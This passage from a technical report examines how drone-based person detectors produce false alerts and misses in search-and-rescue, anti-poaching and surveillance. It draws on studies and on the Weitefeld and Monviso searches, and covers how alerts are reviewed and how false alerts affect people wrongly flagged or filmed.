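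The 16 crops come to 154 KB per frame. At two frames per second, one drone needs about 2.5 megabits per second, and four drones need nearly 10. Sending crops may not save any bandwidth over sending the whole photograph. Each crop is 192 pixels square, taken at a scale where the whole photograph measures 800 × 600, so 16 crops contain about 590,000 pixels, more than the photograph's 480,000. Venkat and Anjali have not compared the crops with compressed full frames. A team that processes its recordings after landing doesn't need to transmit the crops, and the extra computing is modest, at about twice that of one standard YOLO11n run.

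### Keeping only boxes that appear in several images

A detector may mark a rock as a person in one image but not in the next, after a small change in angle or light. Requiring a detection to appear in more than one image removes this kind of false positive without retraining.

Kundid Vasić and Papić (2022), in *Improving the Model for Person Detection in Aerial Image Sequences*, tested an early version of their program on 33 groups of three overlapping photographs. The program compares two photographs by cross-correlation, which slides one over the other to find the shift at which they match best. It then moves each of the detector's boxes by that shift and checks for a box within 200 pixels of the new position in the other photograph. It keeps an object only if the detector boxed it in at least two of the three photographs.

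The detector, trained on HERIDAL, found 330 of the 339 people, counting each person once per photograph, and drew 176 false boxes. The rule then removed 65% of the false boxes and kept all 330 detections. The remaining false boxes were mostly on rocks, shadows, birds and bags that scored high from every angle, and some were hard to tell from people even by eye.

People survived the rule because the detector found them so reliably in each photograph. If it finds a person in any one image with probability p, and the images are independent, the chance of finding them in at least two of three is

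3p² − 2p³

The table compares this with accepting a box that appears only once.

| Chance of detection in one image | At least one of three | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Nearly 100% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |

Someone half hidden by branches belongs in the lower rows, where the rule removes much of the benefit of photographing them three times. Real photographs of one person are not independent, so the exact figures will differ. A team can reduce the loss by using the rule to order the alerts, keeping single boxes but listing them after repeated ones.

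The tolerance can also be too loose. At 2 cm of ground per pixel, 200 pixels is 4 m, so on a boulder field, detections of two different rocks can be mistaken for repeated detections of the same object.

Kundid Vasić and Papić also tried adding a box to the third photograph whenever the detections in the other two agreed. This raised recall but added 30 false positives. Adding boxes only in places that a small network classified as forest made that increase smaller, but the method missed one more person.

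Newer evidence from thermal images also supports this. When Venkat and Anjali gave their small detector a short-term memory across HIT-UAV frames, false positives fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame (interval for the change −0.15 to −0.05). They found no clear gain in recall. Their detector found only about one person in ten, so the result is weak evidence of how memory would affect a better detector.

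### Why motion is a poor cue in a search

Movement distinguishes a walking person from a rock very well, but a filter that keeps only moving objects would discard the people who most need help, those lying still because they are injured, unconscious or asleep. Sambolek, in a doctoral thesis on finding people in drone images, calls a stationary person the predominant case in search and rescue.

Many other things do appear to move. Branches sway and animals walk about. The drone's own flight adds false motion, because tall objects shift against the ground:

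apparent shift = distance flown × object height ÷ (drone height − object height)

If a drone at a height of 50 m flies 5 m, the top of a 10 m tree appears to shift by 1.25 m relative to the ground, even in still air. Aligning the frames to the ground does not remove this shift.

Motion is better used to raise a detection's priority than to discard still detections, so moving boxes can go to the top of the operator's list while still boxes stay on it. A filter that removes still boxes misses fewer people along a fence or border, where people usually walk, but it will drop anyone who stops.

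### Merging thermal images from many viewpoints

Foliage causes misses by leaving only fragments of people visible, and false positives by creating shapes that look like people. Airborne optical sectioning addresses both problems before the detector runs by merging images taken from different positions into one that mostly shows the ground.

The drone flies in a straight line with a thermal camera pointing down and takes a picture every metre. The program has the drone's position and orientation for each picture and a map of ground height, so it can calculate which spot on the ground each pixel shows. It then averages all the pixels that show the same spot.

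When the pictures are aligned to the ground, a person on the ground stays in the same spot while the leaves above shift from picture to picture. With the drone at 35 m, a leaf 15 m above the ground shifts by 0.75 m for every metre flown (1 × 15 ÷ 20), so averaging pictures from a long flight line blurs it. Suppose leaves hide the person in 24 of 30 pictures. Averaging leaves a fifth of the person's contrast, but it also reduces the random variation of the leaves to about 1/√30, or 18%, of its original level. The person appears faint but whole, and the program can then stretch the contrast.

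Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, tested person detection on volunteers lying in forests near Linz, Austria. On merged images, a YOLO detector found 53 of 57 people and drew two false boxes, one on branches and one on a dog. A second YOLO detector, trained and tested on single images, found about half the people, and three quarters of its boxes were wrong. It averaged 18 false boxes per image over one empty conifer wood, while the merged image of the same wood had none. The training images included two other flights over empty forest, a simple form of hard-negative training, but the experiment does not show how much they contributed to the results.

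Those flights took about 10 minutes to scan a 30 m by 30 m square. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) showed that flying in a single straight line works about as well with a tenth of the images. The table gives the paper's results from re-analysing four earlier flights. Each person is counted once per merged image they appear in, giving 204 appearances by 26 people.

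| Images merged | Appearances found, of 204 | False positives | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 144 | 62% |
| 5 | 172 | 55 | 83% |
| 10 | 176 | 38 | 87% |
| 25 | 185 | 27 | 92% |

Merging removed four fifths of the false positives and increased the number of people detected at the same threshold. Most of the gain came from the first few images.

The single-image row can be compared with the 2020 experiment, where average precision on single images was only 25%. The newer detector had trained on people partly covered by leaves, and the older one on people lying in an open meadow. The test flights and the detectors also differed, but Schedl and colleagues suggest that the network learned from the patterns of the covering leaves. This supports the advice to include half-hidden volunteers in any retraining.

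### The flights over Austrian forests

The 2021 team then ran all the processing on the drone in the 17 field experiments mentioned earlier, and the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people. On eight flights along fixed routes, it found 30 of 34 people and raised one false alert. A compass error caused that alert, which disappeared when the team later corrected the compass data.

On the other nine flights, whenever a detection scored 5% or more, the drone checked it by flying a second line over the spot, at right angles to the first, so that different leaves would be in the way. It found all eight people and raised no false alerts. After the second pass, every person scored at least 19.6%, and all four false detections fell to 0.4% or less. With a fixed threshold of 10% and no second pass, the drone would have missed two people and raised two false alerts.

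One of those two people seems to have had no score on the first pass, and the drone apparently found that person only because a false detection nearby sent it back. Eight out of eight is also a small sample, and the true detection rate could be as low as 69% at 95% confidence.

According to the published coordinates, all eight people on the double-checking flights were within about 15 m of the positions listed for earlier flights that had supplied training images, so these locations were not held out from training. Among the fixed-route flights, four were within about 50 m of training flights and four were almost 700 m away. The drone found 15 of 16 people at the nearer sites and 15 of 18 at the more distant ones. That difference could easily be chance, and the strong results at the more distant sites are encouraging, but all of these forests are near one city.

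The main drawback is the slow flight speed. A drone covering a 30 m wide strip at 1 m/s searches 0.18 hectares per minute, or at most 3.6 hectares in a 20-minute flight. A drone photographing an 80 m strip at 5 m/s, as in the earlier HERIDAL example, covers ground 13 times as fast. The camera limited the speed because it delivered one image per second. Early trials with faster video hardware suggested that 4 to 10 m/s was possible.

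The method also works only if the person is warmer than the ground and stays still while the drone takes its pictures. The team flew only between October and April, and even then direct sun produced hot spots on trees and soil. For thermal flights in warmer places, the simplest precaution is to fly at dawn, when Burke and colleagues had far fewer false detections than on their worst evenings.

Later work has extended the idea. Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber (2022) report in *Combined person classification with airborne optical sectioning* that combining the detector's results from several merged images suppresses false detections and strengthens correct ones. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests* (2026) applies neural 3D reconstruction to colour images, which could reduce the dependence on body heat.

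Venkat and Anjali propose a fast colour flight to flag promising areas, followed by a slow thermal flight over them. This would save a great deal of flying, but the colour flight might not flag the area where the person is, because their colour detectors almost never ranked a still person in earth tones among the top 16. A team could instead choose the thermal areas from the search plan. The 2021 drone can already order its route by the rescuers' estimates of where the person is likely to be.

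### Choosing the input size by height

When stones on low flights and bushes on high ones have the pixel size of a person, changing the size of the network's input should help. The drone reports its height, so a program can choose the size for each frame:

input width in pixels = width of ground in view ÷ ground per pixel in the training input

YOLO11n was trained on HERIDAL photographs that each covered 80 m of ground from side to side and were shrunk to 800 pixels wide, so each pixel covered 10 cm. To keep that scale with the 70-degree lens assumed earlier, the input should be about 1,650 pixels wide at an altitude of 117.5 m, 840 at 60 m and 130 at 9.3 m.

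The trail test results fit the rule at the highest and lowest heights, but less well at the middle one. The HERIDAL-trained network did best with large inputs at 117.5 m and with the smallest input tried, 640 pixels, at 9.3 m. At 60 m, it found the walker about twice as often with either tiles or a 1,280-pixel frame as with a 640-pixel frame, although 640 is closer to the 840 pixels the rule gives. Twenty-six samples of one walker are too few to reject the rule or to trust it.

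This evidence is not enough to justify using the rule in a search. Venkat and Anjali say it still needs to be tested on flights at heights that weren't used to set it. Each input size would also need its own threshold.

### Resetting the threshold on site

A team that films empty ground at the start of a search can also use those frames to adjust the threshold until the detector meets its target on that ground. Venkat and Anjali have not tested this either, and the arithmetic suggests two problems.

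Many frames can show the same few rocks. A target of 0.5 false boxes per frame allows 100 in 200 frames, but if each rock stays in view for 24 frames and gets a box in all of them, those 100 boxes come from about four rocks. Four rocks are too few to set a reliable threshold for the next slope. With 25 separate objects, the count is uncertain by about 20% either way (1/√25). At the earlier estimate of 1.3 false alerts per hectare, finding 25 objects takes about 19 hectares, or eight minutes of flying at 5 m/s with no overlap between strips.

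A stricter threshold also lowers recall. On HERIDAL, holding YOLO11n to exactly its target of 0.5 would have cut recall from 45.1% to 36.9%. Resetting the threshold gives the operator a predictable workload, but the same detector then misses more people. The second network kept recall near 50% at the same false positive rate, so it is worth improving the detector's scores before adjusting the threshold.

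The frames must also contain no people. If the missing person is in them, the program may treat that person's box as a false positive and raise the threshold above its score. Searchers should therefore check the ground on foot first.

### Matching remedies to causes

The table includes two remedies from earlier sections, darkened training images and extra aerial collections, for comparison.

| Cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
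|---|---|---|
| Rocks or plants missing from the training images | Hard negatives from similar ground | Good for ordinary photographs and driving scenes; uncertain for people a few pixels wide |
| Too few kinds of aerial scene in training | More aerial collections | Weak: almost no gain on colour images from a new site |
| Detail is in the patch, but the detector does not use it | Second network that rechecks the best crops | Moderate for recall: one run, 15 locations. Unclear for false positives |
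| Boxes that come and go between images | Require or favour repeated boxes | Moderate for people who are easy to find; likely to lose hidden people |
| Foliage in front of people | Merged thermal images | Good for still people in cool weather on slow, low flights, though all near one city |
| Sun-warmed rocks and branches | Thermal flights at dawn | Limited: a few flights, with no detailed weather records |
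| Stones or bushes with the pixel size of a person | Input size chosen by height | Untested as a rule; one small field test partly agrees |
| Scores that shift at a new place | Threshold reset on empty frames from the site | Untested; likely to control workload at some cost in recall |
| Darkness | Darkened training images | Weak: some gain in simulation, none clear on real night images |

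## Using the detector in searches, patrols and surveillance

No remedy prevents every false positive or missed person, so someone has to check the alerts. Before the first flight, the team should decide who will do this, what to do if a check is inconclusive, and when to stop relying on the detector. These decisions depend heavily on whether anyone is known to be missing.

### From a picture to a visit

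Looking at a picture takes about 5 seconds, a second look by drone takes minutes, and sending people on foot can take hours, so each stage should resolve most of the alerts it receives. The long flight in the earlier example produced 640 false alerts. If reviewers dismiss 95% of them from the pictures, 32 remain. A drone that spends two minutes on each needs a little over an hour, and if those checks rule out all but four, a ground team has only those places to visit.

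The reviewer should be someone other than the pilot, who has to watch the aircraft, and should be able to open the full photograph around every box. Reviewers also need a third answer besides "person" and "not a person", because someone half hidden by branches may be hard to recognize, and a reviewer with only two answers may well reject the image. In the search in Japan, all four images that reviewers forwarded showed something they could not explain.

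An unclear alert should stay open, with its position, picture and the reviewer's comment, until someone has seen the spot from another direction or at another time of day. Shadows move during the day, and a view from another direction may show what lies under the leaves through a different gap. How many open alerts a team can follow up depends on what each visit requires, which differed greatly between two operations in 2025.

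### The Weitefeld manhunt

After the murder of a family in the German village of Weitefeld on 6 April 2025, police believed the suspect had fled into a forest of about 60 square kilometres. More than a thousand officers searched for him with helicopters, drones and divers. After three weeks the authorities concluded he was most likely dead, but they still wanted to find his body. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened next.

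On 27 April a motor glider flew over 25 square kilometres of the area at about 300 m and took 30,454 photographs, each 8,416 pixels wide. Each pixel covers roughly 4 cm of ground, so one photograph covers about 340 by 240 m. The team flew around midday to keep shadows short. They also chose a long exposure because the man was more likely to be in the shade, accepting some motion blur and overexposed clearings.

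The team did not expect a program to recognise a body under trees from a few visible pixels, so they asked people to look. In less than five days, 160 volunteers from the police, two universities and the German Aerospace Center searched the 10,659 photographs of a 10-square-kilometre priority zone, working in batches of 110 consecutive photographs. The camera took ten pictures a second, so a batch covers 11 seconds of flight, and one spot on the ground could appear in as many as 85 pictures. The viewpoint shifts slightly from one picture to the next, so a volunteer paging through them may glimpse the forest floor through gaps that a single photograph does not show.

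Each photograph came with a mask from RX, the colour anomaly detector that Manzini and Murphy also used. The mask blacked out everything except pixels with unusual colours. Volunteers could switch between the mask and the photograph, and the instructions warned that the masks could contain false positives and hide relevant places.

The volunteers reported 405 findings, or about 0.4 per hectare, less than half the rate of hits in the Polish search. Reviewers kept 238 and set aside the rest, including cyclists on a path, as irrelevant to the case. An online map showed each finding as a pin with its category, the volunteer's comment and, later, the result of the ground check. Officers could navigate to each pin by phone.

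Police checked all 238 places on 5 and 7 May and did not find the suspect at any of them. They had to clear undergrowth to reach some places, and they used divers and sonar to search small lakes and ponds. Their findings included an old barrel, partly overgrown and full of soil, and a home-made tent, possibly built by children.

His body was found on 5 August in an open field about 200 m from where the flight plan ended. He had hidden in an underground concrete water pipe and died there, and months later heavy rain washed his body out. If he was already in the pipe on 27 April, as seems likely, neither a longer flight nor a perfect detector would have helped.

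### How the programs did on the same photographs

Nathan and colleagues later tested six anomaly detectors on the photographs in which volunteers had first marked their findings. They measured precision as the share of flagged pixels inside the box around a finding. The detection rate was the share of findings with at least one flagged pixel inside the box, which is a lenient test.

| Type of anomaly detector | Precision by pixel | Detection rate |
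|---|---|---|
| Colour statistics (two versions of RX, and principal component analysis) | Below 0.75% | Up to nearly 100% |
| Pretrained neural networks (FRE, FastFlow and EfficientAD) | Below 3.5% | Below 30% |

These percentages are based on pixels, so they are not comparable with the precision of a person detector, which is based on boxes. One finding, which a volunteer took for a shelter, has a box of 74 by 68 pixels, or about 5,000 of the photograph's 51 million. A program that flagged every pixel in the photograph would have a precision of 0.01%. A precision of 0.75% is 75 times better, but it still means that 132 of every 133 flagged pixels lie outside the box around a finding.

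The comparison with the volunteers is somewhat unfair to both sides. The volunteers' findings define the right answers, so when the program flags an odd object that they all overlooked, it counts as a mistake. But the volunteers had RX masks to guide them, so they were more likely to find objects that RX had flagged, which favours RX. The networks had no training on forest photographs, and Nathan and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would improve them.

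They blame much of the poor precision on a lack of context. Context also helps people dismiss boulders that a detector has boxed. In their example, a single pale tree stump looks odd against the moss, but a volunteer who has already seen a hundred stumps stops noticing them.

A program could allow for this by grouping the flagged patches by appearance and ranking those from the smallest groups first. A patch that resembles 200 others on the same hillside would move down the list, and a blue patch unlike any other would move to the top. Nobody has tested this on the Weitefeld photographs, and like any filter it could miss a person, for example by grouping someone in a pale jacket with the stumps.

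The team also split the labelled findings into training, validation and test sets and trained YOLOv12 to draw boxes around persons, shelters, objects and unknown things. Its confidence scores averaged 0.016% and never rose above 2.6%, so it would have drawn no boxes at any threshold mentioned so far. It therefore failed without producing false alerts, unlike the detector in Japan, which drew many boxes on rocks and branches.

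Nathan and colleagues attribute the failure to vegetation that left only a few pixels of many objects visible. The training task may also have contributed, because the "unknown" category has no typical appearance and 405 findings are few examples, even when each appears in many photographs. Nathan and colleagues do not give the size of the network's input. If the program shrank whole photographs to 640 pixels wide, each pixel would have covered about 53 cm of ground, and a person lying in the open would have been three pixels long.

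### What an empty result is worth

When nobody turns up in an area, the planner has to decide whether to cross it off. That depends on the chance that the search would have found the person there. If p is the chance that the person was in the area beforehand, and d is the chance of finding someone who is there, then after a search without result

chance that the person is still in the area = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

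Suppose p, the chance that the missing person is in the search area, is 50%. If the search finds nine people in ten, an empty result lowers the chance to 9%, and the planner can reasonably move on. If it finds only three in ten, the chance is still 41%. If it never detects people in that terrain, as the YOLOv12 scores suggest for people under the trees at Weitefeld, the chance stays at 50%.

To estimate d, the team can take the recall from its own test flights over similar cover and reduce it by the share of alerts that reviewers wrongly reject. It also has to set d to zero for places that no camera can see into, such as the inside of a water pipe.

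### The red helmet on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon and experienced mountaineer, disappeared on 14 September 2024 while climbing alone on Monviso, a 3,841 m peak in the Italian Alps. Helicopters, drones and dog teams searched for him in heavy rain and strong winds until snow ended the search on 9 October. The Italian mountain rescue service, CNSAS, tried again the following summer, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*.

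On 29 July 2025 the rescuers used two drones to take 2,600 photographs of the north face in five hours, covering 183 hectares of steep ground and hanging glaciers. CNSAS had spent a year and a half improving software that looks for unusual colours and shapes, and the software went through the photographs in one afternoon. The places it marked included a small cluster of red pixels in a gully at about 3,150 m.

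The rescuers checked those pixels with a drone before sending anyone up. Rain and fog delayed them, according to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*. They then got up at four in the morning to reach a distant point with a clear view of the gully, and flew the drone to the spot. It showed a helmet, which Ivaldo was still wearing. They sent photographs and measurements to the rescue coordination centre, which sent a fire brigade helicopter to recover the body. The operation took less than 72 hours.

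NDTV mentions "a series of 'suspicious spots'" but gives no number. Even a long list would have been manageable. At the rate estimated earlier from HERIDAL, 1.3 false positives per hectare, 183 hectares would produce about 240 of them. Checking the pictures at 5 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Flying to every spot at two minutes each would take eight hours, which is possible over two days of good weather, but it would be worth looking at the pictures first.

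False positives were tolerable on Monviso for several reasons. The rescuers had a single set of photographs to search and knew that someone was missing. After ten months nobody expected to find him alive, so an hour spent on a wrong spot did not reduce anyone's chance of rescue. The rescuers could check doubtful spots from the air, without putting people on loose rock, and mistaking a boulder for a person harmed nobody. At Weitefeld, checking meant sending officers through undergrowth and divers into ponds, so there was good reason to reduce the 405 findings to 238 first.

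The software's contribution is harder to judge. Croatian rescuers take 5 to 45 seconds to check a photograph. At that rate, checking all 2,600 would take between 4 and 33 hours, which four people could finish in a day, although NDTV reports that people would have needed weeks or months. A few red pixels on a cliff are easy to overlook, so people might well have needed longer or missed them. The weather and season had also changed since the first search, which had used drones too. A red helmet on a mountainside is close to the ideal target for a colour detector, which might have missed a grey one.

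Successful searches also get far more press coverage than unsuccessful ones. Judging the software would require knowing how many other searches CNSAS used it on, and in how many of those it missed a person who was later found inside the photographed area.

The service has since begun using drones regularly. In Giornale di Brescia's *Invece di due ore, dieci minuti*, Simone Lazzarini, who heads its drone unit in one region, says a drone can cover in ten minutes a route that takes a ground team two hours. In dense vegetation the drone only complements the people on foot. It quickly checks open slopes, gullies and ridges, so ground teams can concentrate on the places it cannot cover. This division of labour follows from the arithmetic above, since a drone finding nobody on open rock is much stronger evidence that nobody is there than a drone finding nobody under trees.

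### Anti-poaching flights at night

A search starts with a report that someone is missing, but a patrol usually doesn't, and on most nights there may be nobody for a patrol to find.

*SPOT Poachers in Action* (Bondi, Fang and colleagues, 2018) presented a detector for this kind of work. The conservation programme AirShepherd flew fixed-wing drones with thermal cameras over national parks in Malawi and Zimbabwe at night, along routes based on tips and known poaching hotspots. Crew members watched the live video during flights that could last five hours. If they saw someone, they took manual control, followed the person and guided rangers to the spot. People in the video were sometimes less than 20 pixels in size, and watching for hours leads to lapses as people tire.

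Simple methods gave false positives. Marking the warmest pixels also marked vegetation, and looking for movement marked tall trees. Bondi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on 4,183 thermal frames to find people. They compared it with EyeSpy, the program AirShepherd was using. EyeSpy looks for moving edges and needs eight settings plus six details of the flight, such as height and camera angle. The table gives the results of a 30-minute test flight at a training site in South Africa. The last column is calculated from the precision.

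| Program | Precision | Recall | False boxes per correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 42% | 37% | 1.4 |
| EyeSpy, set up by an expert | 5.7% | 28% | 16 |
| EyeSpy, set up as by a novice | 0.2% | 4% | About 400 |

SPOT was clearly better, and the crews were pleased that it needed no adjusting. But this was one short flight during an exercise, with people in view to find. On three older videos of poachers, SPOT did much worse, finding none of the smallest figures, 0.7% of the medium-sized ones and 1.9% of the largest, even though the team had set a low threshold to avoid missing anyone. The team scored detections with the usual overlap rule, which penalizes tiny figures and probably also EyeSpy, because its outlines had to be converted into boxes.

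Those are shares of appearances in single frames, but a crew needs only one correct detection per person. If a person stays in view for 20 frames and the detector has an independent 0.7% chance of finding them in each, the chance of at least one detection is about 14%. The real chance is probably lower because neighbouring frames are so similar.

People are rarer on a real patrol than in an exercise. If they were in view a hundredth as often as on the test flight, and the number of false boxes stayed the same, SPOT's precision would drop from 42% to 0.7%, or about 136 false boxes for every correct one. Merging would reduce the number of alerts, but some would still divert the aircraft from its route. Twenty detours of five minutes each would take up a third of a five-hour flight, and nobody would be watching the planned route during that time.

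Speed also matters, because a poacher can walk out of view before the alert arrives. An ordinary laptop took 10.4 seconds per frame, and one with a graphics processor took 0.39 seconds. (Bondi and colleagues call the laptop with the graphics processor almost 100 times faster, but by their timings it was about 27 times faster.) Sending the frames to a single remote computer took 0.58 seconds over a fast connection and 2.3 seconds over a slow one, and the connection was poor during part of the test flight.

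*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a later model that coordinates the drones with rangers as part of a larger patrol plan. A drone cannot arrest anyone, but it can flash a light to let poachers know that someone is watching. If it does so too often, poachers learn to ignore the light. The model assumed that a drone always detects a poacher who is there, but the researchers were working to include uncertain detection.

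A planner who assumes that drones detect everyone will send the rangers elsewhere, which leaves the drones' sectors nearly unguarded if recall is like SPOT's. Misses may also weaken the signal, because a poacher who has watched several drones pass without a flash or a follow-up has good reason to stop worrying about them.

### Borders, sites and police flights

A drone that watches a border or an industrial site around the clock has the same problem on a larger scale. In the earlier monitoring example, one drone's video produced 4,600 false alerts per day, even with optimistic merging. If trained reviewers checked every alert and wrongly accepted only 1%, they would still send out a patrol 46 times a day to look for someone who isn't there. With one real intruder every 30 days, patrols would make 1,380 wasted trips for each intruder, detected or not, and would probably respond more slowly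 after a few weeks.

The first change is to restrict alerts to the strip along the fence where nobody should be, which most sites have. This removes all the false alerts from the rest of the picture. Flying a fixed route also helps, because a boulder that caused an alert yesterday will be in the same place today, so the program can keep a list of such positions and lower their priority. It should not ignore them completely, because someone could be hiding behind the boulder.

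Police use drones both to respond to emergency calls and to patrol. When a drone flies to a place an emergency caller has described, someone is probably there, the flight is short, and an officer is already watching the video, so a few false detections do little harm. When a drone patrols a neighbourhood without a report, nearly every person it films is going about ordinary business, and finding people is no longer the difficulty. If a police force gives one false-alert rate for both kinds of flight, that rate is an average over two very different jobs.

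Buyers and the public should ask how many alerts the detector raises per flight hour, what share of them reviewers confirmed as people, how often officers or guards went to look, and how often they found a reason to act. Secrecy about flight locations can be justified. Bondi and colleagues, for example, had students rather than anonymous online workers label their videos, to protect flight locations and strategies. But a programme can publish these figures, including its count of false alerts, without revealing where it flies.

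### How alerts change the way people look

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The choice of threshold should account for this. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raised recall from 53.7% to 61.6% and false alerts from 640 to 1,150. The search gets the full gain in recall only if reviewers recognise people equally well in the longer list. If reviewers pick out 95% of the correct alerts among 640 false ones, they must pick out at least 83% among 1,150, or they will find fewer people with the lower threshold.

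A team can measure this by mixing pictures of volunteers into the list of alerts and recording how many the reviewers accept and how long they take. If they accept 45 of 50, the true acceptance rate for such pictures is probably between 79% and 96%. The planted pictures should be rare and spread over several shifts. If every tenth picture shows a person, the reviewers will stay more alert than they would during a real search, and the test will overstate their performance.

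Automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without checking it, can lead a reviewer to confirm a doubtful detection because the detector gave it a high score. An easy precaution is to hide the score until the reviewer has decided. Teams can test whether this works by planting pictures of rocks that once fooled the detector and checking whether reviewers mistake them for people.

Automation bias does more damage when there is no box. If a detector finds 53.7% of people and a reviewer looking at whole photographs would find 60%, the two together find about 81%, provided they miss different people:

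1 − (1 − 0.537) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.81

If the reviewer looks only at the boxes, the team finds at most 53.7%, less than the 60% the reviewer would find without software. The 60% is assumed, and people under branches are hard for both the reviewer and the detector to see, so the combined result would be lower than 81%. But the comparison explains why the volunteers at Weitefeld were told not to rely on the masks alone. The mask view was black wherever RX had flagged nothing, so volunteers who used only that view could not see anyone RX had missed.

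Reviewing alerts can correct false positives, such as a box around a rock, but not misses, because a missed person produces no alert. Someone therefore also has to look at photographs without boxes, though frames overlap enough that most can be skipped. On the HERIDAL-style flight described earlier, each spot stays in view for 12 seconds, so one frame every 10 seconds shows all the ground at least once. For the flight of 3 hours and 20 minutes, that is 1,200 frames instead of 24,000, which would take one person between 2 and 15 hours at the Croatian rescuers' pace. A team of several people can do that the same evening, while one person can review the alerts in less than an hour.

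### What an alert can cost the people in view

In a wilderness search, a wrong alert mostly wastes the searchers' time. In surveillance, it can also send rangers or police to someone who has done nothing wrong.

SPOT's two classes were "poacher" and "animal". The network learned what people look like in thermal video, but a small white figure doesn't show why someone is in the park. A ranger or a villager on the way home would also be labeled "poacher". The usual scoring counts that detection as correct because it is on a person, and a reviewer who only checks for a human figure will confirm it. A system can therefore reach 100% precision even if every detection sends armed people after someone who isn't a poacher.

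The simplest precaution is to label each detection "person" on the screen and in every message, and to pass on what the reviewer could see, such as two people walking along a road without lights. Whoever sends the patrol should also have a list of the people allowed in the area and where they are. A decision to stop someone needs evidence beyond the detector's bounding box.

Even checking an alert from the air can intrude on the privacy of the person in view. At Weitefeld a head was about 5 pixels wide, too few to recognise a face, but Lazzarini says the Italian rescuers' cameras can magnify up to 200 times. This helps them look into a ravine, and it also means that a false alert in a garden can lead to a close-up of whoever is sitting there. A programme that flies over homes should count these close-ups along with its alerts and delete any that prove irrelevant. The Weitefeld team removed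 photographs that mainly showed built-up areas before the volunteers began, and told the volunteers they could disregard villages.

### When to switch the detector off

A failed check on site is the clearest reason not to rely on the detector. If it misses the searcher in the short test described earlier, a lack of detections over the rest of the area doesn't show that nobody is there. In simulated near-darkness, three types of detector found nobody, so the check has to be repeated as the light fades. It also has to be repeated when the terrain changes, because a detector that works over a meadow may miss everyone at the edge of the wood.

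When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the team can raise the threshold and check again whether the detector boxes the searcher. If it does, they can continue with the higher threshold. If it doesn't, no threshold will both detect the searcher and keep the list manageable, and people will do better looking at the photographs themselves. With recorded images, the team can instead keep the low threshold and have some reviewers work through the alerts in order of score while others look at whole frames.

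The flight can continue with the detector off. The crew can watch the video themselves, fly lower over the most likely places or switch to a thermal camera. Under dense trees, a dog team or a line of searchers on foot may work better.

The search map should record how each area was searched, in what light, and whether the detector passed its check there. Otherwise, an area that a drone crossed at dusk without an alert looks the same on the map as one where the detector had just found a volunteer under a bush. The planner needs to know the difference when deciding the next morning where to send people.
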